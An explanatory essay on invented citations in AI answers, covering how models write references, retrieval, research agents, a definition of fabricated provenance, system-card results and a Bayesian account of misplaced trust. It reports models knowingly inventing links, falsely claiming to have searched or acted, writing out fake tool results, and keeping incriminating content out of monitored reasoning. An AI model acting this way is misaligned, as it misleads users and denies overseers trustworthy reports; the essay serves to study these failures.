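# Invented Sources in AI Answers and Their Effect on User Trust

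## What a citation tells a reader and how a language model produces one

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often give sources for what they write, including scientific papers, court cases, web pages and quotations. A source shows the reader where a statement comes from. Sometimes the source does not exist. For example, an assistant may give the title, authors and journal of a paper that nobody wrote.

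The program behind such an assistant is a large language model, which its developers train on a very large body of text to predict how a text is likely to continue. Language models sometimes produce what researchers call hallucinations, which Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, defines as outputs that appear plausible but contain fabricated or inaccurate information. The term covers both a wrong birthday and an invented court ruling, but the ruling is usually offered as a reason to believe some other statement. Whether that makes it worse is an open question, and answering it requires some understanding of what readers get from a citation and how a model writes one.

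### What a reader gets from a citation

Suppose a student asks an assistant why language models make things up, and it answers, "Part of the reason is how developers test them, since most tests give no credit for admitting doubt. As four researchers put it in 2025, 'guessing when uncertain improves test performance.'" A superscript 1 follows the quotation, and a note numbered 1 below the answer lists four names, a year, a title and a web address.

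This reference is accurate, because *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) does contain those words. But the student's screen would look the same if the four researchers had never written a paper together.

A citation implies that a work exists with the listed title and authors. Quotation marks imply that the work contains those exact words, which is a stronger claim than a paraphrase makes, because a paraphrase can be loose. A citation also suggests that someone consulted the source. Scholars are supposed to cite what they have read, though many also cite work they haven't, and a reader who sees a link under an AI answer will naturally suppose that the system had the page open. Finally, the link lets a reader check the quotation by opening the page and searching for the phrase, and even a reader who never clicks can see that checking is possible.

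Some of these implications can be true while others are false. The paper might exist but not contain the quotation. Or the model might have written the reference from what it learned in training, with every detail correct, without ever opening the paper. In that case, only the implication that it looked the paper up is false.

The format of a citation also affects how easily a reader can check a claim. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on text generation with evidence and found six citation styles, including in-text numbers, separate reference lists and coloured highlighting. A number directly after a sentence lets the reader check that sentence, and a quotation also shows which passage to look for. With only a list at the end, the reader has to work out which source belongs to which claim.

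Citations of scientific papers can also include a digital object identifier, or DOI, a permanent string of characters beginning with "10." that a publisher registers for one document. Entering the DOI on the DOI system's website should lead to the document's current location, even if the publisher has rebuilt its site. A working DOI proves little until someone checks that it opens the cited document. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes references in published papers that pair plausible but nonexistent titles with identifiers that lead to unrelated work.

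Ordinary web addresses have no such registry, and pages often disappear, so a dead link doesn't show that a model made the address up. A web archive, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, can help because it stores dated copies of web pages. An archived copy from 2019 shows that the page existed then, but the lack of a copy is much weaker evidence that the page never existed, since archives cover only part of the web.

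### Writing a reference from memory

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process, without looking anything up at any step.

A language model generates references the same way it generates other text. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) treats a reference as a set of separate fields (author, title, venue, year and DOI), any of which can be wrong while the others are right. The model's training text contains an enormous number of reference lists, and nearly all of them follow one of a few patterns, such as surname, initials, year, title, journal, volume, pages. The details of one obscure paper may appear only once or twice. The model therefore learns the form of references far better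 than their content, and a flawless format shows only that it was trained on many references.

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The request specified the format, including volume and page numbers. The model returned a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with a journal, an issue and a page range. No such article exists. The journal is real, and some of the authors' names seem to come from one real study and the opening of the title from another. The rest of the title and the numbers are invented.

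The model probably produced this citation piece by piece. Once it had written "Chitturi", names that occur near that one in marketing papers became more likely. Once the title had begun with "RFM and CLV", a phrase about customer data was a natural way to continue. The format calls for a journal after the title, so the model added a marketing journal. Each step was reasonable given the one before, but no step required a single paper to have all these parts.

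A language model produces real references by the same process as invented ones. A famous paper appears in thousands of reference lists, so once the model has written the first author's name, the rest of the reference is nearly fixed. Niimi treats accurate recall and fabrication as two outcomes of one mechanism, and expects the outcome to depend on how often the record appeared in the training text. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) calls invented references "phantom references" and describes them as correctly formatted, suited to their context and nearly indistinguishable from real ones unless someone checks.

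Chen and colleagues go a little too far in writing that models relying on memory alone cannot tell the difference, since some models have a partial safeguard against answering without enough information. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time. By default, internal activity pushes this model towards replying that it doesn't have enough information. A familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, suppresses this default and lets the model answer, while the unknown name "Michael Batkin" does not. The safeguard fails when a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person. A request for a paper by a well-known researcher looks like a case in which this could happen.

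Training can also reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues compare a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and a blank earns zero, so even a one-in-a-hundred guess is worth making. They say most of the tests developers use to compare models work this way, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise similar model that admits when it is unsure. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will therefore get models that guess.

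A model can only guess at some facts. Kalai and colleagues give the example of birthdays, since no pattern in the training text lets a model work out a birthday it has not learned. They argue that after the first stage of training, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appeared only once in the training text. A page range or the end of a DOI seems just as arbitrary as a birthday. A title is less arbitrary, which may be why invented titles are so convincing. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title and a different university. All three titles were wrong, though each would suit a researcher in machine learning.

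A language model produces quotation marks and web addresses as tokens, like the rest of its text. It can put a likely sentence between quotation marks, or build an address from a newspaper's name, a date and the words of a probable headline. It can also write that it looked something up without having done so. Anthropic's researchers saw something similar when they asked Claude for the cosine of a large number. Claude wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one with their tools.

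### What changes when the system searches first

Many assistants can now search the web before they answer. Fetching documents for the model to answer from is called retrieval. The system sends a query to a search engine and adds the results to the text that the model continues. The model still predicts tokens, but that text now contains the correct title and address, so copying them is the most likely continuation.

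This doesn't produce references automatically. As Schreieder and colleagues point out, developers have to add a mechanism that points back to the documents. Some systems search and then write, while others write first and then look for documents that fit. In the second case, a reference can be real and relevant even though the document had no influence on the statement.

A language model can get a reference wrong when it writes it out as part of its answer, even if it has searched for sources. Ordinary software can copy the reference instead. Anthropic's *Citations*, a guide for developers who give Claude their own documents, describes how this works. Software splits each document into sentences, and the model marks its claims with pointers to them. The software then replaces each pointer with the quoted passage and its position in the document. An earlier version of the guide guaranteed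 that the pointers would be valid. This prevents invented quotations from those documents, but it doesn't ensure that the quoted passage supports the claim. The current guide also warns developers who extract facts this way that a fact may come back without any citation.

Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes web citations that include the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. OpenAI's guide, *Web search*, describes a response that pairs the answer and its cited addresses with a record of the searches the system ran and the pages it opened. Developers can also request the full list of addresses the model consulted, which is often longer than the list it cites. Such a record lets someone check a model's claim that it looked something up. The same guide notes that the model can choose not to search. Any reference it then gives comes from memory, and a reader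 may have trouble telling.

Search has its own problems. A search result consists of a title, an address and a short snippet, and the model sees the rest of the page only if the system fetches it. What the page says may also be false. Shao recalls that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the summary that Google shows with its search results, took an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers from a real source and presented it as fact.

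### Agents that write long reports

A deep research agent repeats the search many times and writes a long report on the results. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop and chooses which tool to use at each turn. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces the choice to searching, fetching a page or stopping. The agent gathers a pool of documents *D* for a question *q* and then writes a report *r* = *f*(*q*, *D*), where *f* is the language model. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes much the same cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing.

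If a reference appears in the report but its source is not in *D*, the agent never fetched that source. It may have copied the reference from the bibliography of a page it read, or written it from memory.

According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the assistant proposes a plan that the user can edit, works through it, and delivers a structured report with citations, a list of the sources it used and a history of its activity. Several models may share the work out of the user's sight. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) presents a system in which reader agents extract passages from documents and mark where each came from, an aggregator condenses the passages into short reports, and a writer agent writes the final text from those reports. The writer agent therefore works from a summary of extracts, and an error can enter at each handover.

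Claude's research system adds citations in a separate step. *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude*, a summary of the design by the software company ZenML, describes a lead agent that sends out subagents to search and combines what they find. After the research is over, a separate citation agent goes through the report and the documents and decides where the citations belong. A citation placed this way shows the reader where to find support for a sentence, but it is weaker evidence of where the sentence came from.

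### Does inventing evidence do extra harm?

A reader's credence in a statement is how probable the reader thinks it is, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Reliance is acting on the statement, as when a student copies it into an essay or a patient changes a dose because of it. The two often go together, but a lawyer short of time may file an argument he only half believes.

Suppose the student would be 60% confident in a statement if the assistant simply asserted it, and 80% confident if the assistant added a paper and a quotation. If the paper exists and supports the statement, the extra confidence is justified. If the model invented the paper, the student is more confident than the evidence warrants, even if the statement happens to be true.

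It isn't obvious that inventing evidence does harm beyond that of a false statement. A student who ends up believing something true has not clearly lost anything, and one who never looks at references is unlikely to be fooled by a fake one. Shao, writing about hallucinations in general, calls their persuasiveness speculative and asks for experiments. Whether invented evidence does further harm depends largely on facts about readers, beginning with whether a citation makes them more confident in a claim.

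## How an invented source differs from a false or unsupported claim

A statement in an AI assistant's answer can be true or false whether or not the paper cited for it exists. A reader therefore has to check whether the statement is true and, separately, what evidence the answer gives for it.

### Truth and evidence vary separately

Honeybees tell each other where food is by dancing, as the biologist Karl von Frisch explained in *The Dance Language and Orientation of Bees*. The claim that microscopic bees power computers is false. It appeared in an April Fool's story that Google's AI Overview repeated, as Shao recalls in *New sources of inaccuracy?*. An assistant could offer either claim with a real source that supports it, a real source that doesn't, an invented source or no source. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, for example, is a real source that supports neither claim, because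 it discusses how hive bees build their cells but doesn't mention directions by dance or computers.

| Statement | Real source that supports it | Real source that does not | Invented source | No source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: honeybees give directions by dancing | The answer cites von Frisch's book | The answer cites Darwin's *Origin* | The answer cites "Waggle Runs in Urban Hives", an article nobody wrote | The answer only makes the statement |
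| False: microscopic bees power some computers | The answer cites the April Fool's story | The answer cites Darwin's *Origin* | The answer cites "Microapian Processors", an article nobody wrote | The answer only makes the statement |

"Supports" here means only that the source contains the statement. The April Fool's story does contain the claim about computers, so the citation is accurate and the problem is the choice of source. A retracted paper would go in the same cell.

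All eight combinations can occur. A reader who checked only whether statements were true would accept the whole top row, including the invented article, while one who checked only that each source exists and contains the statement would accept the example of bees in computers. In practice the two kinds of error probably tend to occur together, because a model trained on little text about an obscure subject will be short of both facts and references, but a reader can't infer one from the other.

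A claim is unsupported if the answer gives no evidence that supports it, whether the claim is true or false. Everything outside the "supports it" column is therefore unsupported. Neither the statement with an invented article nor the statement with no source has any evidence behind it. But readers can see when a source is missing, whereas a citation to "Waggle Runs in Urban Hives" gives them a specific reason to think there is evidence.

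An invented citation is a false claim, since it amounts to saying that a certain paper exists, and a fact-checker who verified every reference would catch it. It differs from other false claims because an assistant presents it as evidence for something else. When Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants for the title of a dissertation, the invented titles were the answers, so they were ordinary false claims. If an assistant had cited one of those dissertations to support a remark about machine learning, the same invented title would have been presented as evidence for that remark.

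### The definition and its hard cases

Fabricated provenance is a source, address or quotation that does not exist, or a consultation that did not happen, presented in an answer as the basis of a claim. Applying the definition means checking whether the item exists or the consultation happened. The definition does not depend on whether the claim is true, what went on inside the model, or whether anyone believed the answer.

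A true claim attributed to a nonexistent paper still has an invented source. The reader may believe nothing false about the subject, but wrongly believes that the paper exists, and may cite it.

References that are partly right are harder to classify. Suppose an assistant cites *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and adds two coauthors who didn't work on it. The title and year still identify one existing paper, so the source is real but the answer has misdescribed it. The answer fails at reference grounding, which requires that the cited source exist and that the answer identify it correctly. This error can be serious, because a famous name among the false coauthors would give the paper authority it doesn't have. The marketing article that GPT-4.1 gave Niimi is a different failure, because no existing article fits the whole description. That article is invented, even if its parts are real.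 Some cases fall between these two, such as a title with half its words right, and careful people could disagree about them.

A real title with another paper's identifier is also a wrongly identified source, because the paper and the identifier both exist and only the pairing is false. If no publisher ever registered the identifier, the paper is real but the identifier is invented. The classification therefore depends partly on luck, because a model that strings together plausible digits may or may not hit an identifier that belongs to another paper, even though it does the same thing in both cases. This is a real drawback of judging the citation itself, but the alternative is to judge how the model produced it, which outsiders can rarely inspect.

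A dead link is fabricated if the address never worked and stale if it once did. A model without search can also produce a working address from memory. That link isn't fabricated, but any claim that the model opened the page would be.

If an assistant quoted Kalai and colleagues as writing "a model that bluffs will climb the rankings", the quotation would be fabricated, because they didn't write that sentence. Without the quotation marks, the same words would be a fair paraphrase, since the idea is roughly theirs. Dropping a comma from a real quotation is a copying error and doesn't make the quotation invented.

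Crediting real words to the wrong source is also different from inventing a source. The day after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it removed a quotation credited to that model because another model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced the words.

Now suppose a model cites von Frisch's book correctly, from memory, for the statement about dancing. The answer doesn't claim that the model opened the book, so nothing in it is fabricated. If the model adds "I searched for this and checked the book" without having searched, it has invented an act of consultation. The statement, the book and the support for the statement are all in order, and the answer still contains fabricated provenance. (Whether a source that the model did open influenced the sentence beside it is a further matter, which researchers call citation faithfulness.)

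The words "presented as the basis of a claim" are hard to apply in two more cases. The first is the phrase "studies show", which doesn't name a specific source that a reader could look up. Even if no such studies exist, it is better to treat the phrase as a false or unsupported claim about the state of research, and to keep "fabricated" for items specific enough to search for. The second is an invented paper in a reading list that a user asked for. Strictly, the paper is a false answer and doesn't support any other claim. But assistants usually add a line on what each paper covers, and the paper is the only basis for that claim. It makes sense to count these papers as fabricated provenance, especially since the user probably wants to cite from the list.

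### The comparison with research misconduct

Rules on research misconduct contain a similar distinction. The US federal rules for research funded by the Public Health Service define fabrication as making up data or results and recording or reporting them, as when a scientist reports a trial that never took place. Falsification is manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the record no longer represents the research accurately. A scientist who drops inconvenient patients from a real trial is falsifying its results.

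Inventing a paper resembles fabrication, such as reporting a trial that never took place, and citing a real paper for something it doesn't contain resembles falsification, such as altering a trial's results. The comparison is inexact because research misconduct rules cover data and results, and a reference isn't obviously either, though the papers cited in a review article are arguably its data. The rules also count both fabrication and falsification as misconduct without treating fabrication as worse, so the comparison gives no reason to think that an invented source is worse than a misused real one.

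The research misconduct rules define fabrication by the act, whatever the person's state of mind. A finding of misconduct also requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and honest error is exempt. An investigator can therefore establish that the data are made up before asking what the scientist was thinking. The same order works for AI answers, because it is much easier to check whether a paper exists than to determine anything about the model's state of mind.

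It also allows someone other than the model to be held responsible. A researcher who pastes an assistant's references into a grant application without looking at them doesn't intend to deceive. Since a revision in 2024, however, the rules have described recklessness as indifference to a known risk, and the risk of invented references is now well known. If references count as data at all, that researcher could have broken the rules.

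### A taxonomy from hallucination to deception

In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classify misleading output from language models by what it misrepresents, how it misleads, and how far the model was pursuing a goal. They give provenance its own category.

They list seven things a model can misrepresent: the world, its own confidence, its reasoning, its sources, its capabilities, its future commitments and its objectives. They put false facts under "World/System Claims" and invented citations under "Attribution & Provenance", the same separation as between the rows and columns of the table about bees.

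Output can mislead by fabrication, by omission, or by what Shi and colleagues call pragmatic distortion, which is the use of true statements to give a false impression. For provenance, fabrication covers invented citations and quotations. Omission covers text that a model generated from memory without telling the reader, as when it answers a question about what a book says without opening the book. Shi and colleagues' example of pragmatic distortion is an accurate quotation from a paper, used to support a claim that the paper doesn't support. This is a form of misattribution, and checking quotations word for word isn't enough to catch it.

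The scale of goal-directedness runs from "behavioral" to "strategic" deception. Behavioral deception is a side effect of training. The standard example is an invented citation, which a model writes because training rewarded fluent text that looks like a citation. To call a case strategic, Shi and colleagues want evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance that objective, and selected the output for that reason. They stress that the same output can come from either end of the scale. In their example, a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety might lack the facts, might be agreeing with the user because training rewarded agreement, or might have the goal of keeping the user engaged.

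Shi and colleagues' categories don't always match the definition above. They put false reports of tool use under "Declared Capabilities", next to exaggerated claims about what a model can do. That fits "I can browse the web", which is a claim about the model. But "I searched and found this" is about where a particular statement came from, and readers will use it to decide how far to believe that statement, so it belongs with provenance.

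Shi and colleagues also sorted 50 existing benchmarks, or standard tests, into their categories. Twenty-one dealt with claims about the world and three with provenance, and all three tested for fabricated citations. They found no benchmark that tested whether a model fails to disclose that it generated something instead of looking it up. Three probably undercounts the relevant work, since Schreieder and colleagues found 134 papers on generating text with evidence, but the imbalance is large enough that adding some missing entries would not eliminate it.

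### Does fabrication require intent?

For most invented references, the only evidence available is the reference itself. OpenAI's o1 models offered a little more, because they write out a chain of thought, or reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer. The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 12 September 2024), the company's account of how it tested the models, describes a search for deception in 102,443 responses by o1-preview, an early version. Another model, GPT-4o, checked both the reasoning and the answers. The prompts were synthetic, not from real users.

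GPT-4o flagged 811 of o1-preview's responses (0.79%). OpenAI classed 389 of them (0.38% of all responses) as "intentional hallucinations", meaning that the chain of thought held some evidence that the model was aware its answer was incorrect. Another 183 were unintentional hallucinations. The intentional ones arose mainly when a prompt asked for articles, websites, books or similar sources that o1-preview could not easily verify without internet search, and it would "make up plausible examples instead". In OpenAI's example, a user who had been discussing brownies asked for more references. The model wrote in its chain of thought that it could not retrieve actual addresses, "so should format plausible ones". It then gave the user a dozen recipes with fake links and summaries, without any warning.

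The 0.38% figure is a share of all the responses, most of which presumably had nothing to do with references, so it isn't the rate at which o1-preview invented references. The reliability of the monitor, GPT-4o, is also uncertain. OpenAI gives its accuracy as 92% on a small internal dataset. But if it had wrongly flagged just 1% of the honest responses, that would have produced about a thousand false flags, more than the total it raised. Either its errors on the small dataset were mostly missed cases, which would make 0.79% too low, or that dataset didn't resemble the prompts o1-preview answered.

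A second *o1 System Card*, dated 5 December (OpenAI, 2024), kept nearly the same wording about references but gave much lower figures for the finished o1. The monitor flagged 180 responses (0.17%), of which 43 (0.04%) were intentional hallucinations. It is hard to tell how much of this was improvement, because the categories had changed and the December text still describes the completions as o1-preview's. The new categories dropped "unintentional hallucinations" and added one for policies that the model imagined.

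The December example is also weaker evidence of intent. A user asks for papers on a problem with detectors, and o1 produces a 2018 article by Souza and Santos in the *Journal of Synchrotron Radiation*, with page numbers and a sentence about its contents. OpenAI searched briefly and couldn't find it. OpenAI writes that the chain of thought suggests o1 knew it could not find references. But the abridged reasoning it printed contains only a statement that references will follow, and then the list. It has no explicit remark like the one in the brownie example about being unable to retrieve addresses.

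OpenAI found the September results somewhat reassuring because the monitor had found no case of o1-preview trying to deceive a user for any reason other than satisfying the request. *Why is o1 so deceptive*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that inventing references doesn't satisfy a request for them, since the model would surely have said, if asked, that the user wanted real ones. One commenter replied that the brownie case was less clear because the site in the first link is real and has many brownie recipes, and GPT-4o treated the address as real when the commenter probed it. If o1-preview was similar, it may have been guessing at an address it half remembered rather than knowingly making up a false one.

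Later system cards focus less on invented references and more on invented actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as misrepresenting the model's reasoning or actions. OpenAI acknowledges that an earlier model, o3, sometimes made false claims about what it had done. To reduce this, the company gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 impossible tasks, such as ones with a broken browsing tool, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. In a test with broken browsing tools, 11% of its responses were deceptive, compared with 61% of o3's. In conversations representative of real use, a monitor flagged about 2.1% of GPT-5's responses and 4.8% of o3's. These rates aren't comparable with the o1 figures, which came from synthetic prompts and a different monitor.

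GPT-5 did worse than o3 in one category, deciding not to cite sources when its instructions required them. OpenAI adds that many of these cases had no relevant sources to cite. In those cases, leaving out a citation is much better than inventing one, although the model should have explained why it did so. A count of "deception" that includes such cases could go up while the number of invented sources goes down.

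Anthropic's models seem to have improved in a similar way. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview system card, earlier Claude models often wrote out tool calls and their results as if they had queried a database or run a command. Mythos Preview instead replied that it lacked the tool and suggested an alternative.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a model gets a task that would normally need search, but the search tool is unavailable. The test counts how often the model's final message fails to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed ten times as often as Astra. A separate test on coding tasks counted false reports of completed actions, tool access and verification, and Sol's rate was four times Astra's. The search test measures omission at least as much as fabrication,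 because a model that answers from memory without saying so fails even if it never claims to have searched.

The main argument that intent matters is that it affects which remedy to use. Shi and colleagues argue that behavioral deception responds to better training signals and calibration, while strategic deception requires constraints on a model's objectives and ways to detect when they diverge from what developers want. In the brownie example, a model that can't tell that an address is invented needs search or better knowledge of its own limits. If its reasoning already includes the fact that it can't retrieve addresses, training should reward it for disclosing that, which is roughly what OpenAI did with GPT-5. OpenAI also argues, in the GPT-6 Astra card, that a model that misrepresents its work interferes with people's ability to supervise it, and may be showing a general tendency to put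 finishing a task ahead of safety. An innocent error would be a much weaker sign of that tendency.

On the other view, a reader has only the answer to go by, so the student with an invented paper is in the same position whether the model half remembered it or made it up on purpose. Shi and colleagues therefore follow earlier work in defining deception as producing "outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs in recipients", so they don't have to decide whether a model has beliefs or intentions. Shao similarly defines misinformation as content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever its cause. He adds that many remedies for misinformation assume a communicator with motives, and so may not suit a system that has none.

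These views conflict less than they seem to, because one is about diagnosing a model and the other about protecting a reader. Neither makes a good definition of fabricated provenance, because whether a paper exists doesn't depend on the model's reasoning or the reader's reaction. If fabrication were defined by its effect, an invented paper would no longer count as fabricated if every reader saw through it. Defining it by intent would require evidence that is becoming harder to get. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If evaluators counted only the inventions revealed in a model's reasoning, the count could fall while the number of nonexistent papers stayed the same.

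Shi and colleagues write that fabricated references lend false credibility to claims. This is plausible, but their figures measure how often references are invented, not what readers believed.

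## The argument that invented sources add misplaced trust

The idea that an invented reference lends a claim false credibility rests on four premises:

1. Readers raise their credence in a claim when they see a citation for it.
2. The rise depends little on whether the cited source exists.
3. Readers seldom check.
4. Models attach invented citations to false claims about as readily as to true ones.

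If all four premises hold, invented citations produce misplaced trust, meaning more confidence than the evidence warrants. The citation makes the reader more confident in the claim even though the source doesn't exist, and a reader who doesn't check has no reason to correct this. The premise about true and false claims is needed because the extra confidence might otherwise be warranted. If a model invented sources only for true claims, an invented source would be strong evidence that the claim was true.

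### How well the premises hold up

There is fairly good evidence that sources raise readers' trust and that readers seldom check them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found that reference links raised Americans' trust in AI search answers whether or not the links were valid, and *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) mentions earlier research in which sources made people more confident. In an experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), participants looked at the citations in only about a tenth of the answers that had any. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) observed 12 students, whose hover and click rates were below 25% on all nine systems they used.

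The premise that a source's existence matters little to trust needs some qualification, because Ding and colleagues' participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. But the random citations were web addresses from other people's questions, whereas a model that invents a source for a claim about vaccines will invent one about vaccines. Readers who don't open a citation can be affected only by what is on the screen. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, makes the same point about the evaluators that developers use in training: if an evaluator doesn't check citations, a claim with a fabricated citation looks as well supported to it as a claim with a real one.

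The premise about models is the least tested. No study seems to have sorted a model's claims into true and false and counted the invented citations for each. Naboulsi comes closest, with 900 questions on US case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third of the questions had no correct citation, so any source a model offered for them was invented. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate of invention in models that had been through post-training, the later stage in which developers tune a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. It had no such effect on most of the untuned base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would increase invention most where the temptation to invent was greatest, but the increase did not follow that pattern.

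This fits the premise, since there is no obvious reason why a model that invents sources because a user wants them would do so mainly for true claims. The evidence is indirect, though, because Naboulsi measured whether citations were real, not whether the statements beside them were true, and the models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Why a citation is evidence at all

A reader can reasonably put more trust in a claim because it has a citation. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice usually can't assess the experts' reasons, but may still have grounds for thinking that one of them has good reasons. A citation gives the reader of an AI answer grounds of this kind. It also makes the claim appear to have a second source, because the cited paper seems to support what the assistant says.

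Suppose X believes a hypothesis and Y agrees. Goldman calls Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X if Y was just as likely to agree whether the hypothesis was true or false. Y's agreement then gives the novice no further reason to believe the hypothesis. This holds even if Y isn't a blind follower and agrees with X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same for true and false hypotheses. An invented paper similarly adds no evidence for the assistant's claim, because the assistant made up the paper's conclusion.

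In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that opinions can sometimes add weight even when they aren't independent. That dispute is about real people who have influenced one another, so it doesn't apply to an invented author, who has no opinion to count.

### How much a citation is worth

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.6 means odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the standard rule for revising odds in the light of evidence, the odds form of Bayes' theorem. For a citation it becomes:

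posterior odds = prior odds × P(citation given true) / P(citation given false)

The prior odds are the reader's odds before considering the citation, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is above 1, the citation is evidence for the claim, and if it is exactly 1, the citation should not change the reader's odds.

Evidence can be striking and still have a likelihood ratio of 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Sally Clark, whom a British court convicted of murdering her two infant sons. The verdict was later reversed. Both explanations, murder and natural death, imply that the boys died, so the two deaths alone couldn't favour either one.

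Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant makes 1,000 claims, of which 600 are true. The reader knows this rate and so starts with a credence of 0.6 in each claim. The assistant gives real citations for 60% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and invents none. A citation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.1 = 6, which raises the odds that the cited claim is true from 1.5 to 9 and the reader's credence to 0.90.

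Then the assistant also starts inventing citations, for another 30% of both the true and the false claims, and the reader can't tell the invented citations from the real ones. Citations now appear on 90% of true claims and 40% of false claims, so the ratio falls from 6 to 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. A citation should now raise the reader's odds only to 3.375, a credence of 0.77, but a reader who still assumes a ratio of 6 will have a credence of 0.90.

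| What the answer gives | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real citation | 360 | 40 | 90% |
| An invented citation | 180 | 120 | 60% |
| A citation of either kind | 540 | 160 | 77% |
| No citation | 60 | 240 | 20% |

The reader who hasn't adjusted expects 630 of the 700 cited claims to be true, but only 540 are. The entire shortfall of 90 comes from claims with invented citations. If the reader learns that a particular citation is invented, its likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.3 = 1, so the right credence is the reader's starting value of 0.6.

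The gap is wider for claims the reader was inclined to doubt. With a prior of 0.2, a ratio of 6 gives a credence of 0.60, while the correct ratio of 2.25 gives 0.36. So an invented citation can mislead a sceptical reader more than a reader who already half believed the claim.

The argument can also work with a weaker premise about models. If real citations accompany a share *a* of true claims and *b* of false ones, and invented citations accompany a further share *c* of true claims and *d* of false ones, the ratio is (*a* + *c*)/(*b* + *d*). This is lower than *a*/*b* whenever *c*/*d* is lower than *a*/*b*. The argument therefore requires only that invented citations be a poorer guide to the truth than real ones, which is much easier to believe than that they fall equally on true and false claims.

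Assuming that the assistant invents sources for equal shares of true and false claims favors the assistant. Before it invented any, 240 true claims and 360 false ones had no source. To reach 30% of all true claims and 30% of all false ones, it has to invent sources for three-quarters of the unsourced true claims but only a third of the unsourced false ones. A model that invented sources without regard to truth would do so at the same rate for both. If it did so for half of them, 120 true claims and 180 false ones would get an invented source. Learning that a source was invented should then lower the reader's credence in the claim from 0.6 to 0.4, because it would show that the assistant had no real source for it. The likelihood ratio for citations in general, real or invented, would be about 1.45, and the right credence for a cited claim would be about 0.69.

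### Real citations lose value too

Four hundred of the claims in the example have real citations and deserve a credence of 0.90. A reader who knows that some citations are invented, but can't tell which, should give every cited claim a credence of 0.77, so the assistant's invented citations make its real ones less useful.

*The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (Fallis, 2020) similarly argues that deepfakes, realistic videos of things that never happened, reduce the information that videos carry. *Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) explains Fallis's comparison with snakes. Some harmless king snakes are coloured much like the venomous coral snake, so where both live, the colouring is weaker evidence of venom, even though coral snakes are as venomous as before.

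The value that real citations lose depends on how common fakes are. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) reply to Fallis in *Deepfakes Shallow Epistemic Graves* that more false positives may still pose a negligible threat. This would be true of citations if invention were rare. If only 1% of true claims and 1% of false ones had invented citations, the ratio would be about 5.5 and the right credence would be 0.89, barely below 0.90.

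Harris thinks that fakes can do damage even when none are present, if they are likely to appear. On this view, a reader whose assistant often invents sources has weaker grounds for trusting a reference, even in an answer where every reference is real. But Harris argues that fakes threaten knowledge only if they are convincing and relevant, and only in environments where they are likely to appear. Invented papers in chatbot answers therefore needn't cast doubt on a textbook's bibliography.

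### A reader can check a citation

Readers can often expose an invented paper in a minute, but a false claim with no citation gives them nothing to look up. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice can't find out whether it is true, and exoteric if a novice can. Whether two drugs interact is esoteric for most patients, but whether a journal published a certain article is usually exoteric. An invented citation therefore gives novices a chance to detect an error by the assistant themselves. Goldman also suggests that an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get, so one invented paper is a reason to doubt the rest of the answer.

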